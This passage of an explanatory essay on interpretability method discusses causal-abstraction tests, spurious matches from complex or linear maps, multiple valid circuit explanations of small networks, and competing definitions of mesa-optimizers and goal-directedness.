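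1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all strings of text can.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The second and third assumptions explain roughly why this works. If the activations identify the input, a complex enough map can compute what the algorithm would output after a swap. Some pattern of activations makes the network produce that output, so the map can select that pattern. The network then produces the right output even though the map did the algorithm's computation.

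This is a serious problem for claims about internal search. A network that plays a puzzle might generate plans, score them and choose the best, or it might look up each move in a table. Where the assumptions hold, someone using an unrestricted map could match both algorithms to the same network.

The theorem covers only networks that already give the right answers, but in experiments Sutter and colleagues also matched algorithms to networks that did not. On the task with two pairs, they reached over 80% accuracy with a network whose weights were still random. They also tested language models on sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and the model must complete "Kristi gave it to". The algorithm chooses between the two names by their order. With a complex map, accuracy reached 100% even in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. As with probes, high accuracy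 therefore means little without a comparison with an untrained network.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. Testing a map on a new kind of input therefore excludes at least some of the spurious matches. One algorithm for the task with two pairs, which copies the first object, also stayed at around 50% with every map they tried. They suspect their map was too small.

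### Restricting the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. Geiger and colleagues define implementing an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps, so anyone who claims that a system implements an algorithm has to say which maps they allow. For the task with two pairs, matching the algorithm's variables directly to groups of neurons in a trained network had failed, but rotating the activations in a layer was enough to find the algorithm.

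They also use a small circuit to show why the restriction matters. The circuit computes B₁, but then computes the final answer directly from all four objects, without working out whether the second pair matches. Someone could still define B₂ as "B₁ equals the final answer", and this B₂ would be correct in every case. For example, if the first pair matches and the second doesn't, B₁ is 1 and the answer is 0, so B₂ is 0. But the translation has supplied a variable that the circuit never computed separately. To change B₁ without changing B₂, an experimenter would have to replace the rule that produces the answer, not just one value.

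A claim can fail if only linear maps are allowed. In the experiments on pairs, Sutter and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply in the network's third layer with linear maps but not with complex ones. In a language model with 410 million parameters, linear maps became accurate only as the model learned the task, while the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. This makes the linear result look more like a fact about the model, but the researchers admit they can't formally justify preferring it.

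A search limited to linear maps could also miss a variable that the network does represent. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear form, though in 2025 they knew of no causal variable stored that way in a pretrained large language model. If such a search fails, a researcher should therefore conclude only that the network has no linear representation of the variable, since it may still have a non-linear one.

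Linear maps can also produce spurious matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested an absurd grammar rule in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent language model follows this rule, yet the researchers found a linear map that seemed to reveal it. Swapping the coordinate that supposedly carried gender changed the model's preference for "is" or "are" as the rule required.

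The map had joined two unrelated directions in the model's activations. One separates masculine subjects from feminine ones, and the other pushes the model towards a plural verb. Under a swap, a difference along the first direction moves the activations along the second, which never happens in the model itself. The researchers call the result a parasite feature and prove that a linear map can create one whenever the two directions exist and the model's activations are well enough separated. Under stricter conditions, even a rotation can create one.

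A researcher might easily believe their other example. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, Sutter and colleagues found coordinates that seemed to hold this carried one. When they replaced the values there with those from a sum without a carry, such as 18 + 11, the model's answer tended to fall by ten, from 91 to 81. But when they erased these coordinates, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't depend on the coordinates, though it may still use them, since networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

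Erasure is therefore a useful second test, and the path channels in the Sokoban network passed it. Taufeeque and colleagues had also matched directions of movement to individual channels without training a map between the two, so this objection applies much less to their account than to one based on a learned alignment.

### Several explanations of one network

Even with strict criteria, more than one explanation may pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to examine almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is true but not both, or checking separately whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true.

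The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that gave all the right answers on their own, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. On average, a circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations. In a separate search, they started from just two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

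As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, probably because the network had less spare capacity. These are toy networks, and nobody can enumerate every explanation of a large language model. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, which suggests that larger networks also have multiple valid interpretations.

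Part of the difficulty is that two models can agree about the effects of interventions without that agreement determining where the high-level variables are located, a distinction *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes. To locate a variable, researchers also need an alignment, which assigns each variable a separate block of the network. The XOR results show that this assignment may not be unique either.

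One reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts what a network will do and lets people control it. Physicists, for instance, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Another reply is to demand more of an explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring simpler circuits would be enough, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different account. They find it more promising to require researchers to account for every part of the network, including a causal reason for whatever they leave out, and to combine several kinds of evidence.

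The right reply depends on the claim. Someone who wants to steer a network may be content with any explanation that works. Someone who says that a network contains a mesa-optimizer is making a claim about how it works, so a rival explanation without search would undermine the claim. Having many explanations does no harm if they all agree on the point at issue. If every account that passed the tests included a comparison between plans, researchers could be confident about the comparison without knowing exactly which neurons carried it out.

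Geiger and colleagues raise a related difficulty about mistakes. Suppose a network follows the algorithm for pairs except on one input, where it treats two different objects as the same. A modified algorithm that includes this mistake would fit the network perfectly. But the original algorithm is simpler, and only the original allows us to say that the network has misrepresented the objects. Researchers who insist on a perfect match would have to choose the modified version every time. Researchers who use a graded measure can accept a slightly worse fit to get a simpler account, provided they report how much worse the fit is.

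### Four definitions compared

The concepts researchers have looked for in networks differ widely in how many of these choices they fix. In the table, "goal" means a representation of the target, like the cheese channels in the maze network.

| | Mesa-optimizer | Goal | Causal agent | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named variables | Candidates, scores and objective, with no way to measure them | Yes, once researchers choose a target | Yes, including mechanisms | Yes, chosen by the researcher |
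| Specified interventions | None | Replace the target and see where the system goes | Change the mechanisms and see whether the decision rule changes | None, though researchers could rescore after a change |
| Graded scale | No | Partly, by how often and how well the system is redirected | No | Yes |
| Baseline | None | Control edits, if researchers include them | None, since any change of the right kind counts | A uniform guess |
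| Limits on mapping to activations | None | Strict for single channels, looser for trained maps | None, since the experiments treat the system from outside | Not needed for behaviour, but needed for hidden states |
| Stated object | A trained model as it runs | Usually one set of weights over many inputs | Left open, and the answer depends on it | A policy in a given environment |

The definition of a mesa-optimizer specifies the least, which explains much of the disagreement over whether the Sokoban network meets it. Researchers could fill most of the gaps without changing the concept by requiring that candidate plans be readable from single channels or by a linear map, that erasing the plans' scores make the choice of plan worse, and that the same methods find nothing similar in an untrained network. The objective is harder to test for, because researchers must first say what counts as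 representing it explicitly.

MEG specifies the most, but it isn't necessarily the best account of goals. Defining goal-directedness as movement in a straight line would be exact, graded and easy to test, yet a falling stone would satisfy that definition better than a hungry mouse. MEG gives a mouse that always avoids cheese the same score as one that always finds it, unless researchers add a sign to the score. The causal definition excludes most frozen chess networks, which many people would describe as trying to win. Before testing a definition on an unfamiliar network, researchers should therefore check that it classifies stones, mice and chess players sensibly.

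A definition can conflict with ordinary usage and still be justified. People once called whales fish, and biologists were right to overrule them, because grouping whales with mammals correctly implied that they breathe air and produce milk. Theorists who want to exclude frozen chess networks from the class of agents likewise need predictions about how the remaining systems behave or what they contain that nobody would have made from the ordinary meaning of "agent".
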